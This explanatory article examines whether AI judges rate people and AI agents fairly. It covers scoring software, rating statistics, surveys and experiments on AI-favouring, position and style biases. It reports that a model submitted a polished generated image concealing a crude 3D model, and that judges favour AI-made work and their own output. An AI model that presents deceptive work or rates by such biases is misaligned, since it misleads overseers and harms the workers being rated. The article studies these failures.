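# AI systems that evaluate mixed human and AI workforces, and whether their ratings are fair

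## How AI systems rate people and AI agents at work

Performance evaluation means judging how well someone does their job, usually to decide pay, promotion, training or dismissal. Managers have traditionally done this themselves, using forms, targets and output figures, but many now give part of the task to AI. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a report, a customer call transcript or code and return a score with written reasons. A language model that scores, compares or ranks work is called an AI judge.

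Some employers use AI agents to answer customers, write code or process invoices. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. When people and AI agents do comparable or joint work for one employer, they form a mixed workforce. An AI judge may then apply the same scoring guide to a person's work and an AI agent's work. Whether the ratings are fair depends first on how the judge produces them.

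### From a work record to a rating

The process is easiest to see in customer support, because companies that sell rating software to call centers publicly describe how it works. A single call can illustrate the steps.

The software first collects a record of the work. For a call, the record is the transcript plus measurements such as how long neither side spoke and the main emotion in the conversation, both of which appear in Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*. The software can rate only what the record contains, so a support representative who spends an hour helping a new colleague gets no credit for it if the record covers only customer calls.

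Next, the judge receives the record, a prompt (its written instructions) and a scoring guide describing good work. Google's customers write their own scorecard of questions, and the software rates the representative on whether the conversation met the criteria for each one. Microsoft offers ready-made criteria under the acronym CARE (communicate effectively, accountability, resourcefulness and empathy). According to Microsoft's *Elevate support excellence with Quality Evaluation Agent*, customers can also write their own. The wording of the criteria matters a good deal because some leave more to the judge's interpretation. The judge can check the transcript to see whether a representative confirmed the customer's account number, but it must decide whether the representative showed empathy largely from phrasing.

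The judge then returns its rating, which in Microsoft's product consists of a score, a breakdown by criterion and AI-written comments for coaching. An employer can average these scores over a month and compare representatives.

Finally, a person or another system acts on the rating. A supervisor might use it to plan training or set a bonus, and scheduling software might use it to decide who gets the next shift. Microsoft lets supervisors review each evaluation, but the volume makes thorough review unlikely. Google Cloud estimates that manual review often covers less than 1% of conversations and advertises that its software covers 100%, so supervisors would have far more scores to check than conversations they had time to review by hand.

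### Scores, choices and rankings

In the simplest format, the judge sees a single piece of work and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 5, or a pass or fail on each question. Rating 100 reports this way takes only 100 judgments, but the ratings depend heavily on the scoring guide. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) had an AI judge check the answers of simulated business software against a list of expected facts. They acknowledge that their measure does not penalize extra content, even when it is false. An answer with every expected fact and several invented ones could still get full marks.

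An alternative is to show the judge two pieces of work and ask which is better. The judge then doesn't have to apply a consistent standard for what separates a 3 from a 4. But 100 reports make 4,950 possible pairs, so comparing them all takes many more judgments than scoring each report once. Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt, such as favoring whichever report comes first. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat a split result as a tie.

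The judge can also rank many pieces of work in a single prompt, but the prompt is long, and position bias can affect the rank of every piece.

Turning a pile of pairwise choices into one ranking takes some statistics. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns each competitor a positive number, called a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that the judge picks A's work is

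P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A computer searches for the strengths that make the judge's actual choices most likely.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and an AI agent all write market reports. In 15 comparisons of Ana's reports with Ben's, the judge picks Ana's 10 times. In 15 comparisons of Ben's with the agent's, it picks Ben's 10 times. Ana's odds of beating Ben are 2 to 1, and so are Ben's of beating the agent, so strengths of 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 1 for the agent fit these results exactly. The judge has never compared Ana with the agent, but the formula predicts that Ana would win 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of those comparisons. Because the formula can make predictions for pairs the judge hasn't compared, an employer does not have to pay for comparisons of all 4,950 pairs.

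Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same idea on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Each doubling of strength adds about 120 Elo points. If the agent is rated 1,500, Ben is rated about 1,620 and Ana about 1,741. In practice, the two methods differ because Bradley-Terry fits all the results together, whereas Elo adjusts the ratings after every comparison. The adjustment is a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the result and the forecast. With a step of 32, if the agent beat Ana, which had a 20% chance, 32 × 0.8, or about 26 points, would move from Ana to the agent. Elo ratings therefore track recent performance, but they also depend on the order in which the results arrive.

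Neither method corrects a biased judge. Suppose the judge has an AI-favoring bias, meaning a preference for AI-made work beyond what its quality justifies, and that this bias doubles the agent's odds in every comparison with a person. Ben and the agent now split their comparisons evenly, and Ana's odds against the agent fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The fitted strengths become 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 2 for the agent. The agent's rating rises 120 points to match Ben's, although its reports have not improved.

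The new strengths fit the judge's choices as well as the old ones did, so nobody could detect the bias from those choices alone. Position bias is easier to detect because the employer can reverse the order and ask again. To detect a bias in favor of AI, the employer needs an outside standard, such as ratings of the same work by qualified people who do not know its source (an expert baseline). Researchers have mostly looked for such biases in hiring, peer review and writing tasks, not in live performance reviews, so their size in a real appraisal is uncertain.

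The format also affects who is harmed by an error. If each worker gets a separate score, an inflated score for the agent doesn't necessarily lower Ben's. In a ranking, it can push Ben down a place, and some employers attach consequences to rank. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric moved away from relative rankings by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened them since 2022. In 2026, the US government also began permitting forced distributions, which cap how many employees may receive each rating, across the broader civil service.

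### AI that rates only people

Most documented uses of evaluation software involve rating only people. The broadest data come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu published in 2025 for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. About 90% of the American managers worked at firms with software for evaluating workers. The share averaged 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 11% in Japan. These figures cover any software that sets targets, rewards or sanctions performance, or maintains a leaderboard, whether or not it uses AI.

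Most figures on the use of AI in performance reviews come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The work-management software company monday.com paid for a Nielsen survey of 1,701 directors and senior managers in seven countries, conducted in April 2026 at organizations with at least 500 staff. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents used AI to draft individual performance reviews, with the UK figure at 45%. In a separate survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review.

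TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* presents that 33% as a decline from 41% a year earlier. The 41% figure appears to come from ZeroBounce's *When AI Sends the Layoff Email*, a survey of 250 managers by an email-tools vendor. The two companies asked different people different questions, so the apparent decline is not evidence of a trend.

Some managers report using AI in decisions about employees as well as to draft reviews. Resume Builder commissioned an online survey of 1,342 US managers in June 2025, and about six in ten said they used AI to manage people. Of that group, 78% used it to determine raises and 64% to determine terminations, or roughly 48% and 39% of all managers surveyed. More than a fifth of the group said they often or always let AI make decisions without human input. These figures are self-reported, and "using AI to determine a raise"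 could mean anything from asking a chatbot for advice to following its recommendation.

Human resources departments report lower use of AI. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found AI in 39% of HR functions. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, and performance management was not among the top four. Part of the gap may come from managers who use chatbots on their own initiative. In a July 2026 survey by The Predictive Index, a vendor of workplace assessments, 44% of 399 managers admitted to entering employees' names or performance details into public AI tools. *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?*, published by Human Resources Director, reports that only 45% of organizations had a formal written AI policy. When managers use chatbots this way, the chatbot may have only the manager's prompt to work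 from, without an agreed scoring guide.

Some employers provide a dedicated tool. For example, Salesforce has given its own managers an AI assistant called Manager Agent, which helps with performance evaluations, promotions and other tasks.

### AI that assigns the work

An AI system can also affect careers by assigning work, even if it issues no formal ratings. A quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made, according to a Visionary Analytics study for the European Commission, reported by Euronews (Desmarais, 2025). That figure includes simple scheduling software as well as AI, and it does not show how many of the systems divide work between people and AI agents.

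*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "manager agent" that breaks a project into tasks, allocates them to human and AI workers, and monitors progress. It chooses workers using a record of each one's capabilities, availability and cost. That amounts to rating people and AI agents on a common scale, even if no one sees the ratings. A low estimate could also perpetuate itself, since a worker who never receives difficult tasks cannot show the ability to do them. The researchers tested managers built on GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, in 20 simulated workflows. The managers struggled to complete the work, respect the constraints and finish on time all at once. *Human Tool* (2026) goes further, describing an AI system that leads the work and calls on people much as it would call on software, within limits on capability and consent.

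Researchers have also studied "manager clones", AI stand-ins trained on a particular manager's messages and past decisions. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined how such clones might be used. Participants pictured clones attending meetings, passing on information, automating routine tasks and extending a manager's guidance, and they worried about accountability and trust. Some executives have released AI avatars of themselves, but the workshops used invented scenarios. They show what people hope for and fear from clones but did not test how clones rate staff.

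### People and AI agents on one scale

There is very little documented evidence that any employer ranks people and AI agents against each other, though some practices come close.

Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on organization or work charts. The MIT IDE, a research center on the digital economy, reports the same figure and adds that 31% already frame AI as a teammate or employee. Listing an agent on a chart does not mean the company appraises its work. Matthew Kropp of BCG, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2026) that "there's no performance reviews for AI", because a person has to answer for what the software does.

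The firm Asymbl gives its AI sales representative a job description, performance targets and documented feedback from human colleagues, according to Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One*. The article, published on a platform vendor's website, describes people reviewing one agent and does not show that agent being ranked against its colleagues.

Workday, which sells HR systems, offers to manage and measure AI agents on the same platform as employees. Using one platform does not necessarily mean applying the same standards to both. Workday's *The Performance-Driven Agent* argues that evaluation frameworks designed for humans do not really suit AI agents.

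Call centers come closest to ranking people and AI agents together. Microsoft's evaluation software monitors both human representatives and AI agents against preset criteria. Webex's *Building Trust in AI Agents* advertises AI scoring of every call, chat and email, with both groups in a single view, and Calabrio's *Omni Agent Performance Scorecard Templates* offers scorecards that apply the same standard to both. An employer could use scores like these to produce a joint ranking in minutes. But all three are vendors' descriptions of what a product can do, and none documents a customer that has ranked its staff against its AI agents, or set pay or cut jobs on that basis.

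An employee's rating can also depend indirectly on an AI agent's. UC Today's *AI Not Optional* reports that the Australian lender Lendi will assess staff partly on how well their AI agents perform. An error in the agent's score then causes an error in the employee's, even though the two are never ranked together. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), citing another study commissioned by monday.com, reports that managers in Singapore already find it hard to tell how much of the work they review came from AI. When a manager cannot separate the two contributions, an AI judge that sees only the finished document has no better way to do so.

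## Do AI judges prefer AI-made work?

Several experiments have found that AI judges choose AI-made work far more often than people do. Some of that preference may be deserved, so researchers measuring bias toward AI have to subtract the deserved part.

### Measuring the excess

The expert baseline supplies that part. The researcher compares the experts' gap between AI-made and human work with the judge's gap:

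Excess gap = (judge's score for AI work − judge's score for human work) − (experts' score for AI work − experts' score for human work)

If an AI judge favors AI work over human work by more than experts do, this positive excess gap indicates bias toward AI. Suppose a judge scores market reports from 1 to 5, and its averages are 4.2 for an AI agent's reports and 3.6 for employees' reports. The judge prefers the agent's reports by 0.6 points, but this raw gap doesn't establish bias, because experts might prefer them by the same amount or not at all.

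| Experts' average for the agent | Experts' average for employees | Experts' gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Suppose an AI judge gives an agent's reports an average score of 4.2 and people's reports 3.6, and experts score the same reports. If the experts' averages are 4.0 and 3.4, the judge is 0.2 points more generous than the experts to both, so it favors neither. If the experts' averages are equal, the judge's whole 0.6-point preference for the agent's reports is bias. If the experts' averages are 4.5 and 3.5, the judge undervalues the agent's reports even though it prefers them.

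When the judge picks between two pieces of work, a simpler measure is how much more often it picks the AI-made one than experts do. If the judge picks the AI-made work 75% of the time and experts pick it 60% of the time, the judge's excess is 15 percentage points.

An AI judge that picks AI-written work about half the time can still be biased. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that AI models picked AI-written literary text 49.5% of the time when they had no information about authorship. That rate would be fair if expert readers were also evenly divided, but if the experts picked the AI text only 30% of the time, the models would have a bias of almost 20 points toward it.

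The measure is only as reliable as the expert ratings it uses as a baseline. Experts can dislike AI-made work for reasons unrelated to its quality, and an AI judge's higher rating might reflect a strength they missed.

### The experiment behind the claim

The claim that AI judges favor AI-made work draws heavily on *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS. The study adapted a classic method for studying discrimination, in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the apparent ethnicity of the applicant's name. Laurito, Davis and colleagues instead varied whether a person or a language model had written the description of an item.

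The team collected 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written ad, abstract or plot summary. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one each from the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families) then wrote competing descriptions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human ad to a list of features, so the models had the same facts but not the human wording. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract, and the prompt limited the length of their abstracts because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much as the human authors. For the films, the models had only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

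The same five models also acted as judges. Each saw a human description beside an AI description and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The team presented every pair in both orders. To check quality, it also asked human research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The assistants judged only pairs in which the AI description came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

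| Items | Writer of the AI text | People choosing the AI text | AI judges choosing the AI text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product results are the most striking, because people mostly preferred the human ads while the AI judges chose GPT-4's ads almost nine times in ten. People also leaned toward GPT-4's text for papers and films, so the judges' preference for it may have been partly justified there. GPT-3.5's film summaries were the only AI text that people chose more often than the AI judges did, and the difference was small.

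The human side of the comparison consists of only 13 research assistants from an online job board, with six working on each set of items. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. Nothing suggests that the assistants were specialists in the papers they judged, so their ratings don't provide an expert baseline.

The gap between the AI judges and people on papers also depends on how undecided answers are counted. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), reports that for abstracts written by GPT-4, the assistants chose the AI abstract 167 times, the human abstract 88 times and neither 24 times. The judges' percentages leave out answers with no clear choice. Doing the same for the assistants would raise their AI share from 60% to 65%, narrowing the gap by about five points. In that version, the team called the papers result inconclusive because GPT-4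 might simply write better abstracts.

Both ads described the same product, so neither choice was a mistake. The experiment shows which writing sways the judge when the products are identical, but it does not show that the judge would choose a worse product because an AI wrote its ad.

Position bias, however, may have made the preference for AI text look weaker than it was. Suppose a judge picks whichever text comes first 80% of the time and chooses by content the other 20%, picking the AI text in nine out of ten of those cases. If the AI text comes first in half the prompts, then out of 100 choices it gets 40 because of its position and 18 because of its content. The researcher sees the AI text chosen 58% of the time, although the judge picks it 90% of the time when choosing by content.

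Position bias was a problem in the data. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid answers in the team's public files and matched every published figure, though the 100 papers appear there as 93 items. For 27 runs, the files also record how often the judge picked the first text. In these runs, for a median of 40% of items, the judge chose the same slot even after the texts swapped places. Removing those items changed the share of choices going to AI text by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Showing both orders stops position bias from helping one side, but the bias still pulls the result toward 50%.

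Żatuchin also found that the five models all chose GPT-4's product ads most of the time, at rates from 77% to 95%. The developers have since replaced all five models, so these percentages are a poor guide to the judges an employer would use now.

### Ranking human and AI literature reviews

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on longer work and with a much stronger baseline in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and gave them literature reviews (summaries of the research on a topic) in fields they knew. Each expert saw two anonymous drafts side by side in random order and compared them on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. The experts could pick a draft, declare a tie or reject both, and they could look up the cited papers.

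The team collected about 3,000 of these judgments and used the Bradley-Terry and Elo methods to rate nine AI systems and the human authors as a group. It then had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model judge a sample of 500 comparisons. These are the ratings for overall usefulness.

| Source of the draft | Experts' rating | Qwen judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
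| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked human drafts first, while the judge ranked them eighth. The experts rated human drafts 220 Elo points above GPT-5.2's, which means a human draft would win about 78% of the time. The judge rated GPT-5.2's drafts 2,180 points above the human ones, which would give the human draft about one win in 280,000. The excess gap is the sum of these two differences, 2,400 Elo points.

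Neither probability is exact. A sample of 500 comparisons can't establish odds of one in 280,000. The formula produces that figure by combining one-sided results, such as humans losing to a middling system that loses to GPT-5.2. The experts' ratings also seem to exaggerate the human advantage. They give GPT-5.2 a 22% chance of beating a human draft and every other system 10% or less, so AI drafts should have won less than 22% of direct contests overall. They won 23% of those with a clear winner (208 of 904). Even so, the experts clearly preferred the human drafts, while the judge preferred the AI drafts.

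The judge ranked the nine AI systems almost as the experts did, with only two swaps between neighbors. The correlation between the published ratings is 0.97 for the AI systems alone and 0.64 with humans included, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly opposite ones. (Zhao and colleagues report a still lower figure of 0.467 for the full ranking.) An employer who had tested this judge only on the work of AI agents would have had good reason to trust it.

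The judge ranked two AI systems, GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, below the human authors. Its ratings imply that a human draft would win about 58% of comparisons with GLM 4.6 and 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts rated both systems much lower than the judge did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge mistook fluent, polished writing for quality. It also saw only the drafts, so it could not check whether citations supported the claims.

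A second AI judge gave little protection against error. On overall usefulness, pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time. The Qwen judge agreed with experts 61% of the time, but with another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, 75% of the time. The 61% somewhat understates the judge's agreement with experts because it automatically gets half credit whenever the experts declared a tie or rejected both drafts. An employer who saw two AI judges agree could still easily mistake a shared error for confirmation. The experts were a less reliable standard on some of the narrower questions, agreeing with each other only 56% of the time about support for claims and suggestions for research.

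### Calibrating the judge

Zhao and colleagues then tried to bring the judge's ratings closer to the experts' by adding examples to its prompt. Their calibrated version, LitJudge, is given three past comparisons of similarly structured drafts and three of drafts on similar topics, along with the experts' verdicts. It also gets three research suggestions from reviews by human experts. This raised the correlation with the experts' overall ranking from 0.467 to 0.792. Randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.634, so about half the improvement came without matching them to the drafts.

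Other judges depended less on examples. Without them, GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.809. With LitJudge's examples, their correlations rose to 0.952 and 0.976, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 0.636 to 0.673.

These correlations can't show whether the bias against human drafts was mainly a fault of the Qwen model. A judge that ordered all nine AI systems exactly as the experts did but moved humans from first place to sixth would still have a correlation of 0.82, higher than either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved without examples. A correlation of 0.976 across ten sources is more reassuring, because it is possible only if the judge ranked the human drafts first or second.

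The calibration worked on AI subfields that the team had held back, and in a small biology trial it raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.88. But the research suggestions in the prompt came only from human drafts, so the judge may have learned the style of human reviews as well as the content of good ones. The human lead also depends on the AI system. In a separate comparison, Open Deep Research, a tool designed for research reports, came within 80 points of the human authors. Calibration on today's examples could therefore go out of date as AI writing improves.

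### Grading professional work

Paid work can be used to test whether an AI judge stays calibrated. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, ring designs and animated ads. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version and decide whether the AI's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would.

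The developers tuned the judge on work by four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted AI-made projects 10 to 12 percentage points more often than human evaluators did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for humans, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90.

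The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's poor skill with professional software, not a preference for AI-made work. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge that didn't open and examine the 3D model would miss the deception. The excess gap is real in such a case, but it comes from overlooked defects, and better software skills might close it.

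*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to everyday work by ordinary employees. Nine teaching assistants on a programming course each wrote feedback on 30 student answers, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on all 90 answers in the set. Three of the researchers scored every comment from 0 to 10 without knowing its source, using criteria such as whether it identified the student's mistake without giving away the answer.

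The AI feedback deserved some preference. The researchers gave it an average of 8.5, while the nine assistants' averages work out at 7.9, and only two assistants scored higher than the model. But when o1 scored the same comments, it rated the assistants' feedback lower than the researchers had and the AI feedback higher. Unlike the human raters, o1 had not practiced together with other raters on sample comments. More importantly, it was grading its own output, so the study can't separate a general preference for AI-made work from a preference for the judge's own.

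Other studies compare AI and expert graders on AI-made work alone. They can show whether a judge is generous or accurate but not whether it favors AI over people, because a judge that is equally generous to everyone has no excess gap. The results vary a good deal:

- In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five AI judges scored AI-written assessments of merchants' financial risk. With the models' names visible, their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 human experts.
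- In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own reports on bias in criminal sentencing and was slightly harsher than the human evaluators, by 0.05 overall. It was much stricter about how the reports explained the limits of their data, giving 0.75 where people gave 0.94.
- In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test covered only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.
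- In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with medical specialists about which AI tool gave the best answers but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5's ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists' ratings. The judges also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did, and pooling several judges still left the correlation just below zero.

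GPT-5.5's judgments agreed well with experts' on research reports but poorly on clinical questions. An employer can't assume that an AI judge that rates one kind of work well will do the same for another.

### When the excess gap misleads

Even a careful comparison with human ratings can produce a false alarm. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairings of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. They used word patterns to identify papers and reviews that people had written with AI help. Their subject was therefore AI-assisted work and AI-assisted reviewers, not AI agents and AI judges. At one conference, ICLR, the average ratings in 2024 and 2025 were:

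| Paper | Review without detected AI help | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Without detected AI help | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Reviewers with and without AI help both gave AI-assisted papers lower ratings. The gap was 0.97 points among reviewers without AI help and 0.59 among those with it, so reviewers with AI help favored AI-assisted papers by 0.38 points relative to unassisted reviewers. This looks like bias, and the 0.38-point difference stayed almost the same when the researchers adjusted for subject area.

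AI-assisted reviewers' apparent preference for AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers accounted for paper quality. These reviewers were kinder to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by AI tended even more strongly to bunch ratings together, whatever the quality of the paper.

Bunching can create a false excess gap. Suppose experts give human papers an average of 5 and AI-assisted papers an average of 4. A judge that halves every difference might give them 5.5 and 5. The experts' gap is −1 and the judge's is −0.5, so the excess gap is 0.5 in favor of AI-assisted papers, even though the judge treats papers of equal quality identically. If the AI-assisted papers were better than the human ones, the same halving would look like bias against AI. To avoid both errors, a researcher needs to compare human and AI work that experts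 rated equally good.

Bunching can't explain all the earlier results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people thought the AI feedback was better, so a judge that bunched its scores would have narrowed the gap, but o1 widened it. Bunching also can't reverse a ranking, which the Qwen judge did with human literature reviews.

### From experiments to performance reviews

None of these experiments took place in a live performance review. Their judges looked at finished pieces of work, usually one or two at a time. A review may cover months of work and include qualities such as reliability, which can't be judged from a single document. The excess gap of 53 points on product ads therefore can't be used to predict any particular error in an annual rating.

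The findings apply more directly to software that scores individual pieces of work and averages the results, as call-center products can. Averaging evens out random errors but not a consistent bias, however many calls the software scores. Detailed criteria don't reliably fix this. The Qwen judge agreed with experts most on coverage of the literature, which is relatively easy to check, but GPT-5.4 agreed with them more on structure and research suggestions than on coverage.

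A bias matters more to an employee whose scores are close to the competition's. One of the teaching assistants averaged 8.67 against o1's 8.5, a lead that a small bias could erase. Another averaged 9.63, a lead that only a much larger bias could erase. An employer that looked only at the average bias would miss this difference.

Most employees who compete with AI agents can use AI themselves. A judge that rewards AI-written prose may therefore favor employees who use AI for their reports over colleagues who write unaided, even in a workplace with no AI agents. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of keeping up a "gate tax". This favoritism may not occur, however. In the peer-review data, apparent favoritism toward AI-assisted papers turned out to be leniency toward weak ones. Those data are also the closest evidence on managers who draft appraisals with a chatbot, because a person remained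 involved in the reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviewers who used AI were considerably less lenient than AI working alone.

To find out how its own AI judge behaves, an employer needs people to grade a sample of the work. The research group Epoch AI did this kind of human grading on its own real tasks, holding AI output to the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A follow-up on six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none met the employee standard. If an AI judge rated that output as equal to acceptable staff work, Epoch could use its human grades to identify the error.

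## The style features that AI judges reward

When the Qwen judge ranked human literature reviews eighth out of ten, Zhao and colleagues suspected that it had scored fluent writing as if it were quality. Fluency is a style feature, a property of presentation that can vary without changing the substance. If AI judges reward style features that are common in AI-made work, an AI agent can outscore a person whose work is just as good.

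Researchers measure how much an AI judge rewards a style feature by changing that feature in a text, keeping the substance the same and comparing the scores. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may change other things too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting each text twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The model had rewritten both versions, so most side effects of rewriting should cancel out when their scores are compared.

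The experiments below use chatbot answers, research papers, exam essays and mock interviews. None took place in a live performance review.

### Length and formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested length with 50 pairs of answers. A language model expanded the short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. To test formatting, Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, a code for headings, bullet points and bold text. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer or formatted version minus how often it chose the other, so 0 means no preference and +1 means it always chose the longer or formatted version.

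| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Three of the five judges rewarded padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers. All five could recognize when extra length added content. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025 that their developers have since replaced.

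Experts seem to care less about length than AI judges do. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, examined 99,277 articles from the UK's national assessment of university research. In many fields, abstract length correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' scores. These correlations are across different articles, so they can't show that adding words would raise a score.

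The preference for Markdown was stronger and more consistent than the preference for length, but it depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the Markdown version for math and factual questions but showed no overall preference for creative writing. Headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, so some of the preference could be justified.

The evidence on whether people share it is mixed. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, and neither served as an expert in the subjects. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare lists with ordinary paragraphs and found that they liked lists about as much as reward models did. (A reward model is an AI model trained to predict which answers people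 will prefer.)

Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding reduced the preference for Markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also increased some judges' preference for longer, padded answers, from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o. An employer that reduces one bias should therefore check whether it has worsened another.

### Confident wording

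Writers soften claims with hedges, such as "perhaps" and "it seems", and strengthen them with boosters, such as "clearly". In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, instructing it to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately from 1 to 10.

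All six reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The ratio ranged from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. Claude's average scores for the two versions differed by only about 0.4 points, but that difference was often large enough to change a decision. Only the confident version scored high enough for acceptance in 21% of papers, compared with 2.8% where only the cautious version did.

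Much of the gap was a penalty for caution. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six reviewers scored them below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The penalty may be partly fair, because a heavily hedged claim can read as a weaker one. The cautious versions also scored lowest, though still high, on an automated check of whether the rewriting had preserved the facts.

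A judge can agree well with people and still have this bias. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835). An employer that tested it only on ordinary papers would have missed its preference for confident wording, which was the largest of the six.

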